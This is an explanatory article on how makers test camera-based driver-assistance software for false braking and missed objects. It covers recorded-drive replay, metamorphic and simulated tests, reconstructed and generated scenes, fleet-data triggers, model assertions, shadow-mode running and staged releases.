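In a replay, the new software's decisions don't affect the car. Suppose a recorded car passed a shadow at a steady 100 km/h, and the new version would have braked for it at 4 m/s². After 1.5 seconds, the braking car would be 4.5 metres behind the recorded one and 6 m/s slower. The replay continues with images from the faster car, which soon gets close enough for its camera to resolve the texture of the road. The false detection may therefore end sooner in the replay than it would in traffic. The recording also can't show whether a driver behind would have stopped in time.

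When the old version brakes unexpectedly in a recording, the front of the car dips and the camera's view shifts. The new version then receives images that its own driving might never have produced, so engineers should base the comparison mainly on the seconds before the braking began.

Small steering errors are even harder to judge. If the new version steers slightly left for every image, the recorded car still stays in its lane, but a real car would drift until its cameras had a view that no recording contains. *Model vs System Level Testing of Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes testing a model on stored data as much cheaper and faster than testing the whole system on the road, but it also cites research in which such tests missed faults that appear only when the system is driving.

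Wrong labels can also change a test's result. Suppose each image is labeled only for whether there is an obstacle ahead, and 4 of the 400 labels in the shadow slice are wrong. If all four images count as negative flips, correcting their labels turns them into positive flips. There are then 16 negative and 12 positive flips instead of 20 and 8, the loss shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1, and *p* rises from 0.036 to 0.57.

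A test set also becomes less reliable each time engineers use it to choose between networks. Suppose they train 20 equally good candidates, any two of which differ on 28 of the 400 shadow images. The best of the 20 will score about 1.7 points above the average by luck, and that advantage will disappear on the road. Engineers can reduce this effect by keeping a second set for the final decision and regularly replacing its recordings. Permanent tests are especially prone to this problem because engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes them.

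## Testing under simulated light and weather

A recorded drive fixes both the light and the car's path. If engineers recorded an overpass at noon, replaying the drive can't show how a new software version would handle the overpass's longer shadow in the late afternoon. Simulation lets them move the sun, add a shadow or thicken the fog while the rest of the scene stays the same. In a *closed-loop simulation*, the car's actions also change what its cameras record next.

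Simulation can show the consequences of the new version's actions, which replay can't. If the new version brakes for a shadow, the simulator can place a truck close behind and record whether the truck stops in time. It can also let small steering errors add up. *ZYT-World* (2026), which describes a simulator built for this purpose, points out that tests on fixed recordings can't do this.

### Metamorphic tests

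An altered scene often has no label for the correct driving response. Engineers may still know that a small change in brightness should make almost no difference, even if they don't know exactly how fast a car should approach a junction in light rain. A *metamorphic test* runs the software on an original input and an altered one, then checks whether the two outputs have the expected relationship.

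To test a tree shadow, engineers might start with a recording of an empty, sunny lane without shadows. They add the shadow of a branch 6 metres up, with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon. They cut red light in the shade to 10% and blue light to 30%, as in the earlier example, and blur the shadow's edge by 22 centimetres along the sun's direction. They apply these factors to the raw sensor readings because processed pixel values may not be proportional to light. The shadow also has to stay fixed to the road as the car approaches, so in the example camera it appears 23 pixels below the horizon at 60 metres and 47 pixels below at 30 metres.

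The test compares the acceleration *a* that the planner requests in each pair of images:

*|a_shadow − a_original| ≤ 0.5 m/s²*

Engineers can choose the tolerance by rerunning the original recording with slightly different sensor noise. If the requested acceleration varies by up to 0.2 m/s², a limit of 0.5 m/s² leaves some margin but is still far below the 4 m/s² of a typical false stop. Engineers might also limit the sideways shift of the planned path to 10 centimetres. A version fails if it exceeds either limit for more than 0.2 seconds.

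Suppose the old version requests −0.1 m/s² on the original recording and −0.3 with the shadow, while the new one requests −0.1 and −1.9. The differences are 0.2 and 1.8, so the old version passes and the new one fails, which is a negative flip. After running 400 such recordings, engineers can count flips in both directions and apply the same paired test as in replay.

Testers can also vary how dark the shadow is. If, as the shadow darkens, the old version first fails when 15% of the light gets through and the new version first fails at 40%, the new version brakes for paler shadows. Testing only with a shadow that lets through 50% of the light would have missed this, because both versions pass that test.

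A metamorphic test checks only consistency, so a car that brakes equally hard with and without the shadow passes. Engineers therefore need to check separately that the original output is acceptable. They also need tests in which the output should change, such as one that adds a stopped vehicle to the shaded lane. *TigAug* (2025) tests traffic-light detection both by changing the weather or adding a camera effect, which should leave the detection unchanged, and by changing the light from red to green, which should change the detection to green.

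When a test adds fog to a scene, it is better to require that the car go no faster than it did without the fog than to require the same speed. A car ought to slow down in thick fog, and a same-speed rule would penalise it for doing so.

### DeepTest and its successors

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested three neural networks that steered from camera images and had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition. They changed the brightness and contrast of road images, blurred, shifted and rotated them, and added rain and fog with Photoshop filters. They also used a search procedure to combine changes so as to activate as many of each network's units as possible.

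To decide whether a network had failed, they used the steering angle *θ_human* recorded for the original image. The angle *θ_altered* that the network chose for the altered image passed if

*(θ_human − θ_altered)² ≤ λ × MSE*

Here *MSE* is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images, and *λ* sets the tolerance. The main results used *λ* = 5. For the network called Chauffeur, with a reported error of 0.06 on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, that allows a deviation of about 14 degrees. The test was therefore lenient, yet it still flagged 6,339 errors:

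| Change to the image | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Combined changes found by search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Single simple changes, such as brightness | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |

Almost two-thirds of the errors came from one network in fog. Chauffeur made more errors in rain, so a test in only one kind of weather could have ranked the networks wrongly. The counts also depend heavily on the tolerance, *λ*. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduces the rain errors from 741 to 63, but leaves 2,801 fog errors.

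Tian and colleagues checked the flagged images by hand and judged the steering safe in 130 of them, about 2%. They also retrained Epoch on some of the altered images, which reduced its error in fog from 0.18 to 0.10. But the test used the same artificial fog as the training, so the network may have learned to handle that effect and not real fog. DeepTest is now mainly of historical interest. The networks it tested controlled only the steering, so it couldn't test for unexpected braking, and it did not include cast shadows.

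A more recent system, *AutoMT* (2025), replaces the filters with generative models. Its language-model agents select a metamorphic relation from a database to fit the recording's time of day, weather, road type and objects. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, adds or replaces an object and adjusts the lighting and shadows to fit. A video model trained on driving footage then turns the edited image into a video.

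The video model's edits should look more natural than DeepTest's, but the model may also change a kerb or a distant car. A failed test then no longer shows that the intended change caused the failure. Adding a shadow to a recording with a fixed formula is cruder, but it leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

### Three ways to create a scene

Even with a shadow added, the car in a recording can't leave its recorded path. For closed-loop tests, engineers need a scene they can view from new positions. They can build one in a game engine, reconstruct it from a real drive, or generate it with a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will develop.

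| Method | Source of light and shadow | Common problems |
|---|---|---|
| Game engine | Calculated from the positions of the sun and objects | Simplified materials, reflections and shadow edges |
| Reconstruction | Copied from the recorded images | Old shadows remain when the sun or an object moves |
| World model | Generated from patterns in training videos | Shadows may not match the sun or the objects that cast them |

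#### Game engines

A game engine gives engineers precise control over the simulated sun and an exact list of every object in the scene. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies and found that the most common simulator was CARLA, which is open source and built on a game engine, and was used in 45 of them.

Many engines produce shadows by rendering the scene from the sun's direction and storing the distance to the nearest surface in each cell of a grid. A point on the road is in shadow if its cell records a surface closer to the sun. If a grid of 2,048 by 2,048 cells covers a square 100 metres wide, each cell is about 5 centimetres across, which is too coarse to reproduce the 0.6-centimetre blur at the edge of a kerb's shadow. The engine may also blur every shadow by the same amount, although in reality a branch's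 shadow is much softer than a guard rail's.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that, according to testers at several companies, materials, reflections and sensor behaviour differ between simulation and the road. They considered perception particularly hard to test because many surrounding conditions affect it and its errors can carry over into planning and control. A simulator good enough for testing a planner may still be unsuitable for testing how a camera system handles shade.

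The simulator's exact list of objects is still useful for checking what a driving system detects. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) compared this list with the objects detected by Apollo, an open-source driving system. In one simulated run, Apollo detected a pedestrian only intermittently until about half a second before the car hit them.

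#### Reconstructed drives

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network trained to reproduce recorded images of a scene. It can then render the scene from new positions. Gaussian splatting does the same using many soft, coloured blobs in space. *Real2Sim* (2026) combines Gaussian splatting with scene editing and simulated physics so that engineers can change a recorded drive.

Both methods are attractive for testing cameras because they start with real asphalt, trees and shadows. But a basic reconstruction stores a shadow as a dark area of road. If engineers move the sun, the old shadow stays where it was, and if they delete a parked car, its shadow may remain. To correct this, the software has to separate the road's reflectance from the light falling on it, which is also difficult for perception systems.

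Rendering new viewpoints is also difficult. Khan (2024), in *AutoSplat*, writes that ordinary Gaussian splatting is hard to use on roads because it assumes a static scene and there are few camera views. A car usually records a street from a single path, so when the simulated car swerves, its cameras face surfaces that were never recorded, and the software has to estimate what they look like.

#### Generated video

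XPeng, a Chinese car maker, uses a world model for closed-loop tests. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes how the model generates video for seven cameras from the car's planned motion, the positions of other road users and the layout of the road. A text description sets the weather and lighting. Engineers can also supply a reconstruction of a real place, so the buildings and road stay the same while shadows and reflections change.

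Describing low sun to a video model in a text prompt is less precise than setting the sun's angle in a game engine. The model doesn't trace light from the sun to the road, so a pole's shadow can look convincing and still point the wrong way. XPeng also removed overexposed footage and footage from dirty lenses before training. This makes the generated video cleaner, but it probably left the model few examples of severe glare to learn from.

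Errors can also build up because a world model generates each new stretch of video partly from its own earlier output. For example, a shadow that slowly changes shape could make a car brake for a reason that would never occur on a real road.

Simulation speed is another limit. *ZYT-World* reports 4 images per second for seven cameras on two graphics processors. At that rate, a car travelling at 100 km/h moves about 7 metres between images. A test at 4 images per second can't reveal a detection that flickers from one image to the next at 36 images per second, although engineers could run the simulation slower than real time to generate more images per simulated second.

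### Using a diffusion model to find rare failures

The methods described so far test conditions that engineers have thought of. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, instead used a diffusion model to search for surroundings in which a detector fails. They cut a vehicle out of a photograph, kept it unchanged and used text prompts to have the model fill in a new background with conditions such as fog, glare, snow or yellow autumn leaves. At each step, the software adjusted the image to increase the detector's error.

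The detector failed on 6.58% of the generated images. The researchers examined 81 failed images of a car. The detector missed the car in 46, reported a false object in 27 and misclassified the car in 24, with more than one error in some images. Missed cars were common in low-contrast scenes with fog or rain, while trees and roadside signs often led to false detections. When part of the road was visible behind the car's roof, the detector sometimes classified the car as a truck.

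The software searched for failures, so the 6.58% figure doesn't estimate how often a detector fails on the road. The pictures also came from only a few original photographs. Because the vehicle stayed unchanged, a car photographed in sunshine could end up in fog with sunlight still on its paint. The researchers found that the images the detector failed on resembled the original photograph about as much as the other generated images did, but this doesn't show that either group was realistic.

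Some failures persisted when the researchers changed the car's colour or the season, or turned the image into a video, so those failures did not depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. GPT-4o's automatic explanations were much less reliable. It received a heat map of the areas that had influenced the detector and had to explain possible errors without being told whether any had occurred. For car images that caused no failure, it avoided reporting nonexistent errors only 17% of the time. Engineers would be better off using the images as suggestions for what to look for in real recordings.

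### When the fault is in the simulator

A camera system may fail a simulated test because of the simulator itself, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call a false alarm. It may also pass in simulation but fail on the road, which they call false confidence. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence can lead them to release a dangerous update.

More realistic images don't necessarily solve the problem. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result of a test near a braking threshold. They recommend running the same tests in simulation and on the road and counting both kinds of disagreement. Suppose engineers do this for 200 tests:

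| | Fails on the road | Passes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 8 | 12 |
| Passes in simulation | 6 | 174 |

The simulator and road results agree in 91% of the tests, but the simulator missed 6 of the 14 real failures, and 12 of the 20 failures it reported were false alarms. A simulator that reported a pass on every test would match the road results more often, in 93% of cases.

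Engineers can catch many simulator faults with a control run, which reproduces the original drive in the simulator without changes. If the new software version brakes in the control run but not on the real recording, the simulator is the likely cause. If it brakes only after they add a shadow, they can check the result against real recordings with a similar sun angle or repeat the test on a track. Comparing two software versions in the same simulator does not fully control for simulator faults, because the new version may be more sensitive to rendering errors that never occur on the road.

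#### Faults in the test software

The software that connects a simulator to a driving network can also affect the result. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested a released driving network on the same scene with the same weights, but changed how often the network stored an image in its memory. The network's vehicle detection score was 0.481 out of 1 when it stored an image every half second and 0.420 when it stored every image.

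*One Verdict Is Not Enough* examined such effects in tests of world models themselves. It used 506 pairs of short videos, each pair showing one physically possible event and one impossible event, such as an object passing through a solid barrier. The model had to pick the possible one. Each test ran four times, giving the model a different amount of the video each time, and the majority answer counted as its verdict. A two-to-two split was inconclusive.

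The researchers then revised the test software for V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, without changing the model's weights. The first revision fixed a bug that had included empty entries in an average. Accuracy rose only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but the outcome category changed for 11 pairs. Eight of those switched between right in all four settings and wrong in all four.

The second revision changed how the software used earlier images. Accuracy rose to 51.1%, even though the number of pairs judged correctly fell from 228 to 226, because more pairs were inconclusive and the calculation excluded them, leaving 442 pairs instead of 470. Results changed category for 214 pairs, getting worse for 114 and better for 100.

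Guessing would give about 50%, so V-JEPA 2 did no better than chance overall. A model that is good at its task might change its answers much less. The study also covered only two revisions of one model, and its videos did not show driving. Still, both revisions would have passed an accuracy check, so a car maker that updates its world model should compare individual test results as well as the total.

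### How well simulated and real errors agree

In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) directly measured how perception differs between real and rendered images. They reconstructed 111 daytime scenes from nuScenes, rendered images at positions where real ones existed, and ran three camera-based detectors on both. FCOS3D, which processes one camera image at a time, lost more than half of its mean average precision on the rendered images. BEVFormer, which combines several cameras, lost the least of the three.

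The researchers also measured *detection agreement*, because a detector can score equally well on real and rendered images while making different errors on each. They scored the detections from the rendered images using those from the real images as ground truth, then did the reverse and averaged the two results. Agreement fell with distance. The loss in overall performance came mainly from missing and false objects, which are the errors a test for unexpected braking has to measure.

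These were fairly easy conditions for the reconstruction method. The rendered positions lay between recorded ones, but a car that swerves in a closed-loop test needs views from positions farther from the recorded ones. The researchers also left out night and heavy-rain scenes because no reconstruction method for driving could handle lens flare or spray at the time. The results therefore don't cover some of the conditions in which cameras have the most trouble.

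Training on some rendered images narrowed the gap. It raised mean average precision on rendered images by 74.1% for FCOS3D and 45.5% for PETR, the third detector, though results on real images were slightly worse. A maker that retrains a network for the simulator has to ship the retrained version, or the network it tested will differ from the one it ships. Retraining can also introduce negative flips.

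Camera images from ordinary simulators can also differ a lot from real ones. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared real driving with full simulation and with mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle with virtual elements. Camera input in the full simulation matched real input poorly, which contributed to failures in driving behaviour. Mixed reality was closer to real driving on every perception measure. It could be a useful intermediate step for testing braking, because using a virtual pedestrian avoids putting a real one at risk.

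Some claims that simulation matches reality are based on very little real-world testing. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) ran extensive tests in CARLA and then made two real drives, at 10 and 25 mph, towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. Detection was late or failed in ways similar to those in simulation, and the paper concludes that its simulations accurately reflect real perception. Two drives can show that such failures also happen on the road, but they are too few to show how often simulated results match real ones.

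A simulator may be good enough for release decisions if it ranks software versions correctly. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports a test of this on six versions of Xiaomi's driving software. The simulator and real-car rankings matched for two faults, dangerous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because one scale counted successes and the other failures.

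This is encouraging, but six versions is a small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.24 to −0.99, so the true relationship could be weak. The six versions may also have differed from each other more than successive releases do. Neither fault is specific to shadows or glare, so a maker would need a separate comparison before relying on the simulator for those conditions.

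## Finding perception errors in fleet data

Replay can test a new version only on recorded roads, and simulation only in conditions that engineers have thought to build. Customers' cars encounter many other roads and conditions, but nobody can watch all that driving. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) spoke of 500 years of driving, more than Tesla could ever store.

Makers program their cars to upload only selected recordings. A *trigger* is a rule that makes a car save and upload a recording when something notable happens, such as a driver overriding the car's braking. Engineers label the recordings, look for similar ones, and use the collection to train and test the next version of the software.

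### Following one shadow error

In the earlier example, a car travelling at 110 km/h braked at 4 m/s² for the shadow of an overhead sign 80 metres ahead. Suppose the driver presses the accelerator after one second. A trigger for this case might require the system to brake harder than 2 m/s² and the driver to press the accelerator within three seconds. If the car always keeps the last 30 seconds of sensor data in temporary memory, it can save the approach as well as the braking.

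*Tesla AI day 2021* (Karpathy, Elluswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings, or clips, that last 45 seconds to a minute and contain video, the car's GPS position, odometry and motion sensor readings.

The next step is to label the images with hindsight. When the car braked, it had only the images up to that moment, and the shadow was too far away to show any texture. The labelling software also has the later images. They show lane lines running through the dark area, and the car drove over the spot about three seconds after it began braking. No stopped vehicle could have been there, so the software can label the road as empty in every image, including the first.

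Hindsight also improves speed labels. If *x(t)* is the position of the car ahead at time *t*, software in the moving car can estimate its speed only from the past:

*v ≈ [x(t) − x(t − Δ)] / Δ*

Labelling software can use positions on both sides of that moment:

*v ≈ [x(t + Δ) − x(t − Δ)] / 2Δ*

If the car ahead is braking steadily at 6 m/s² and *Δ* is half a second, the first estimate is 1.5 m/s too high and the second is exact. The labelling software can also run networks that are too slow to run in a car, and people can correct the result. But later images don't always settle the question. If the driver changes lanes before reaching the shadow, the car never passes over the spot.

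One clip is too little to train on, because the network might learn only to ignore the shadow of that sign. Engineers can find more clips by searching stored recordings for similar scenes or sending the fleet a new trigger. In 2021, Tesla's network sometimes lost track of the car ahead when a truck dropped snow in front of the camera. *Tesla AI day 2021* describes how Tesla collected similar clips from its fleet and automatically labelled 10,000 of them within a week, which would have taken people several months. The company did the same for about 200 conditions.

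To collect more clips like the one of the sign's shadow, engineers could add a trigger that saves a clip when the network detects a stopped vehicle ahead and then loses it before the car reaches it. Suppose this brings in 3,000 clips, of which 2,400 show shadows and 600 show real vehicles that drove away. Engineers should keep the 600 in the training data so that the network doesn't learn to ignore dark vehicles. The original clip becomes a permanent replay test, so engineers leave it and other clips of the same sign out of the training data.

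### Signals from drivers and owners

A driver takeover is an obvious trigger because it often means something was wrong with the car's path. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) includes a clip in which a driver intervened after the car came close to someone walking a dog at night. In a simulation based on that clip, newer software passed the pedestrian with more room.

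Many takeovers have nothing to do with perception. The driver may want a different lane or be impatient. Engineers also can't tell from the clip alone whether the car was about to correct itself when the driver took over. A driver who isn't paying attention doesn't take over, even though that is when an error is most dangerous.

Pressing the accelerator while the car is braking is a more specific sign of a false detection. Owners usually responded this way to the slowdowns NHTSA investigated. This signal misses slowdowns that end before the driver reacts, and it disappears when annoyed drivers stop using the function. It can also be misleading, because a driver might press the accelerator before noticing a real obstacle. The label should therefore be based on the later images rather than the accelerator press.

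Neither signal exists in a driverless car without pedals, such as the Cybercab. A passenger can complain but may not know whether the car had a good reason to brake.

Owner reports are slower and less precise than triggers, but they can describe errors that no engineer expected. For example, Cybertruck drivers blamed painted arrows and a cyclist symbol for sudden swerves. Reports are most useful when they give a time and place that engineers can match to a recording. The number of reports is a poor measure of how common an error is, since complaints about unexpected braking rose sharply after press coverage.

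### Disagreement between sensors and between images

A car can also detect some errors without any human reaction, by looking for contradictions in its own data. The idea goes back to *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), which searched unlabelled recordings for missed cars. It looked for places where a tracker had followed a car from earlier images but the detector no longer reported one. It also compared images from two neighbouring cameras, looking for cars that the detector found in one image but not at the matching place in the other.

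Some of these contradictions come from tracker drift or a poor distance estimate, so the researchers trained a second program to separate real misses from false alarms. It uses features such as the suspected car's size, position and overlap with other detections. They trained it entirely on video game images and tested it on the KITTI set of real street images.

For the best of three detectors, the tracking method achieved an average precision of 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.87 when every contradiction counted as a miss. The tracking method flagged 1,335 errors and the two-camera method 1,509, but they had only 493 in common. A maker that used only one method would therefore miss many errors that the other finds. The researchers also mapped suspected errors in Oxford and found that some junctions had about twice the error rate of similar-looking ones.

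The score of 0.94 measures how well the program sorted the suspected misses it flagged, not the share of all missed cars it found. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't find an object the detector never reports. They also left out false positives, partly because test drivers easily notice a car that stops or swerves for nothing. That was reasonable for a test fleet, but it excludes the errors that cause unexpected braking.

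#### Model assertions

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned such checks into short pieces of code that engineers can write for any model. A *model assertion* takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score that is above zero when an error seems likely. One assertion, called flicker, flags an object that vanishes briefly and then returns. To measure precision, the researchers checked 50 randomly chosen cases that each assertion had flagged:

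| Assertion | What it flags | Cases with a model error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object that vanishes briefly and returns | 96% |
| Appear | An object that is present only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | Camera and lidar detections that don't match | 98% |

In the remaining flicker and appear cases, the error was in the code that links an object from one image to the next. Each figure is based on 50 cases and is therefore approximate; the 95% confidence interval for the appear assertion runs from about 76% to 95%. The researchers tested flicker and appear on night-time street video because their driving data contained only two images per second, too few to reveal a flicker.

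High precision means that engineers waste little time on false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many errors the assertions miss. The assertions did catch some errors that a simpler, common way of choosing images for labelling would have missed. That method selects the images on which the network is least confident, but some of the flagged errors had confidence scores higher than about 94% of all detections.

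Kang and colleagues also used assertions to improve the models. On the street video, using assertions to choose which images to label reached a set accuracy with 40% fewer labels than choosing at random or by low confidence. When the software automatically corrected inconsistent outputs and trained on the results, mean average precision on the street video rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100 without new human labels. For the camera detector on driving data, the score rose only from 10.6 to 14.1, which is still very poor.

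Automatic correction could make a shadow error worse. If the detector reports a shadow as a vehicle in nine images out of ten, a flicker rule that fills the gap will add a vehicle to the one image the detector got right. A person or a later image has to confirm that the object exists before the rule fills the gap.

The false vehicle in the example lasted about 1.5 seconds, so an assertion that flags only objects present for less than one second would miss it. A two-second limit would catch it, but would also flag real cars that appear briefly between others. For this error, it might work better to flag any stopped vehicle in the lane that vanishes before the car reaches it, unless it drove off or another vehicle hid it.

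Comparing sensors has a similar difficulty. In one example from Kang and colleagues, the code checks whether the camera system has detected each object that lidar detects. This finds objects that the camera system has missed, but not a shadow that the camera system mistakes for a vehicle, because lidar detects no object there for the code to check. To find the shadow, engineers also have to check whether lidar has detected each object that the camera system detects. Neither check helps when both sensors make the same error, as may happen under a bridge.

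#### Using the behaviour of other cars

The movements of other vehicles can reveal that a car has missed an object or misread a traffic light. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes logical rules for finding these errors. The software groups vehicles that make the same manoeuvre near the same place within 20 seconds. If several vehicles change lanes at one spot far from a junction, and the car has detected nothing there, the software infers that it missed an obstacle. If a group of vehicles is crossing in front of the car at a junction, the car's light is probably red, even if the network reported another colour.

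The paper reports that the rules accurately detected obstacles and traffic lights that perception had got wrong, but it tested them only in the CARLA simulator. On a real road, several cars may change lanes because of an exit or a closed lane ahead rather than an obstacle. The method also needs other traffic, so it would miss a log lying on an empty road at night.

The same reasoning could help identify false positives. If the car ahead has just driven through the place where the network reports a stopped vehicle, the network has probably mistaken a shadow for a vehicle. Kimbrell and colleagues also suggest running the rules only when the network is uncertain, which saves computing time but would miss confident errors that model assertions can catch.

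### Silent running

In shadow mode, new software runs in a car without controlling it. The new version receives the same live images as the version that is driving, and the car records where their outputs differ. NVIDIA, whose chips Tesla used to train its networks, describes how Tesla logged the mistakes of a network running in shadow mode and turned them into training data.

Silent running is especially good at finding new false positives. Suppose the old version drives toward a tree shadow at a steady speed while the new one, running silently, outputs a command to brake at 4 m/s². A few seconds later the car passes over the shadow, which shows that the new version was wrong. Engineers have then found a negative flip on a real road without the driver noticing.

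A disagreement between the two versions doesn't always show which is wrong, and errors that both make produce no disagreement. Comparing the silent version with a human driver can reveal some of these shared errors. If a person slows for a pedestrian and the network plans to continue at the same speed, the network may have missed the pedestrian. This comparison also works when the driver is not using driver assistance. But people make mistakes and brake for their own reasons, so their behaviour is not ground truth.

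The silent version's decisions don't affect what the cameras record, so silent running has the same weakness as replay. The car, especially an older one, may also lack the computing power to run a second complete network at full speed. In 2026 Elluswamy said that Tesla's software uses both of the car's main chips when both are working.

There can also be too many disagreements to review. If a million cars each drive 40 km a day and the two versions disagree about braking once every 1,000 km, there are 40,000 disagreements a day. Reviewing each for one minute would take 667 hours. A practical solution is for every car to send a count, which takes almost no data, and for a few randomly chosen cars to also send the recordings.

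### From hand-written triggers to automated searches

Tesla gave its most detailed public account of triggers in June 2021, when Andrej Karpathy, then head of its AI team, explained how the company had trained a network to work without radar. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* reports 221 triggers. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), they included disagreement between cameras or between camera and radar, entering or leaving a tunnel, and cars carrying objects on their roofs. Developing the triggers took four months.

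Tesla went through the loop seven times. Each time, it ran the network silently in customers' cars, compared its output with the old network's output, the radar data and the driver's behaviour, then corrected errors, added examples and retrained. The final dataset contained a million 10-second videos, with 6 billion labelled objects, and took up 1.5 petabytes. The videos cover about 2,800 hours of driving and, at 36 frames a second, average roughly 17 labelled objects per time step.

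The account is now mainly of historical interest, because Tesla has since replaced that system with an end-to-end network, and cars without radar can't provide the comparison with radar. It is also a warning, because complaints about unexpected braking started rising that November even though Tesla reported that the camera-only network outperformed the old combination of cameras and radar. Seven rounds of the loop did not prevent the rise, though its cause is unclear.

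Karpathy doubted that software could create the triggers automatically. According to TechTalks, he thought general triggers would not represent the actual errors well. A person has to realise, for example, that tunnel entrances are hard for a camera.

Makers have since automated more of this work. Elluswamy said that by 2025 Tesla was also using small networks to detect specific scenarios, and comparing the model's predictions with what then happened. The second method is more general because nobody has to name the scenario in advance. If the model predicts that a stopped vehicle will still be there in two seconds and the road turns out to be empty, the car can save the clip whether the cause was a shadow, a tyre mark or something else.

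Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, says in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) that its Meteor software finds failures in millions of hours of driving data and generates a hypothesis about the cause of each. Meteor then searches for similar scenes to test the hypothesis and selects training examples. Mobileye says the whole process runs without human involvement. In one example, which starts from undetected hazards on the road, the hypothesis is that the network gives too little weight to small, low objects that blend into the surface. A second program, Genario, creates artificial versions of the scene in other light and weather.

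Searching for similar scenes is a sensible way to tell a repeated weakness from an isolated failure. But Mobileye doesn't report how often Meteor's hypotheses are correct or how many failures it overlooks, so its claims don't refute Karpathy's objection. A hypothesis can also fit the retrieved scenes and still be wrong. If the missed objects are both small and in shade, engineers need scenes with small objects in sunlight and large ones in shade to find out which property matters.

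Retraining on the clips engineers find can cause negative flips, which are errors on inputs the previous model handled correctly. Elluswamy called this a "whack-a-mole problem" and argued that a large enough end-to-end model can avoid it by learning from all the data together. He also said that makers need good tests to catch new errors before release. It seems safer to assume that these tests will be needed.

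### What fleet data leaves out

The hardest errors to find are missed objects that nobody reacts to. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the driver has no reason to brake, and the old and new software versions may both miss the pedestrian in every image. Without braking, disagreement between versions or inconsistency between images, no trigger fires, although the same error could be fatal if the next pedestrian steps into the road.

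Drivers react to some perception errors more often than others, which can distort training as well as measurement. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 false alarms and 1,000 missed objects in a month. Drivers press the accelerator in 700 of the false alarms but take over in only 50 of the misses, because most of the missed objects are not in the way. Engineers then receive 14 times as many clips of false alarms as of misses, although the two errors are equally common. If they train the network on clips in that proportion, it may become less likely to detect real objects. The following month's data will still look better, because drivers press the accelerator less often and most of the additional misses don't lead to a takeover.

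Triggers also tend to capture the kinds of errors that engineers expected. A team that writes a trigger for dark shadows may never receive a clip of a car swerving around a white arrow. Broader triggers, such as one that fires on any unexpected change of path, reduce this problem but send more clips that contain no error.

Makers have to choose among those clips because upload capacity is limited. At 20 megabits a second, a 1.5 GB clip takes ten minutes to upload. If uploads wait for home Wi-Fi, cars parked on the street will probably send fewer clips, and those cars may spend more time on crowded city roads.

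Privacy law narrows the sample further. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats footage of identifiable people as personal data, so a maker needs a legal basis, such as consent, to collect it and may collect only what its purpose requires. If owners can refuse to share video, the clips come only from those who agree, who may drive in different places and in different ways from those who refuse. Some countries may be missing altogether. Elluswamy said that Tesla had no data from China when it first shipped the software there. He presented this as proof that the network copes with unfamiliar roads, but it also means that Tesla could not check Chinese recordings for errors before the release.

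Drivers also choose when to use the system. If they switch it off in fog or on roads where it has braked needlessly before, the fleet records fewer errors in those places. Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page supporting the company's application for European approval, acknowledges that such choices may bias its comparisons between FSD and manual driving. It also states that Tesla can't directly sort fleet-wide data by weather, time of day or lighting. Without such sorting, the company can't calculate how often its cars make a given error per kilometre driven in low sun. Each trip's time and GPS position would be enough to calculate the sun's height, so the obstacle may be how Tesla has organised the data.

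Makers can correct part of the bias by also saving clips at random times. Elluswamy warned that most randomly chosen driving is boring highway driving, and errors in it are rare. If a false alarm occurs every 7.7 hours, about one random 10-second clip in 2,800 contains one. A sample of 100,000 clips would contain about 36, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. At 1.5 GB each, those clips would take up a tenth of the space of Tesla's 2021 collection, but someone would still have to label them all, even those in which nothing seems to happen.

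## Detecting a new fault after release

Recorded drives, simulation and silent running don't catch every new fault, so some reach customers' cars. The maker has to notice a fault before the update reaches many cars. It also has to work out whether a rise in errors comes from the new version or from something else, such as the lower sun in autumn.

### Staged release and rollback

In a *staged release*, the maker sends an update to a small share of cars first, perhaps 1%, and widens the release in steps if no fault appears. Internet companies call the first step a canary test. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes a streaming company that gives the new version to a tiny, randomly chosen group of users. If the new version produces more errors than the old one, the company halts the release and goes back to the old version.

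Each step also has to last long enough to include the conditions in which a fault might appear. A week of clear weather can't reveal a fault that occurs only in fog, and a step that runs from Monday to Thursday misses weekend trips on unfamiliar roads.

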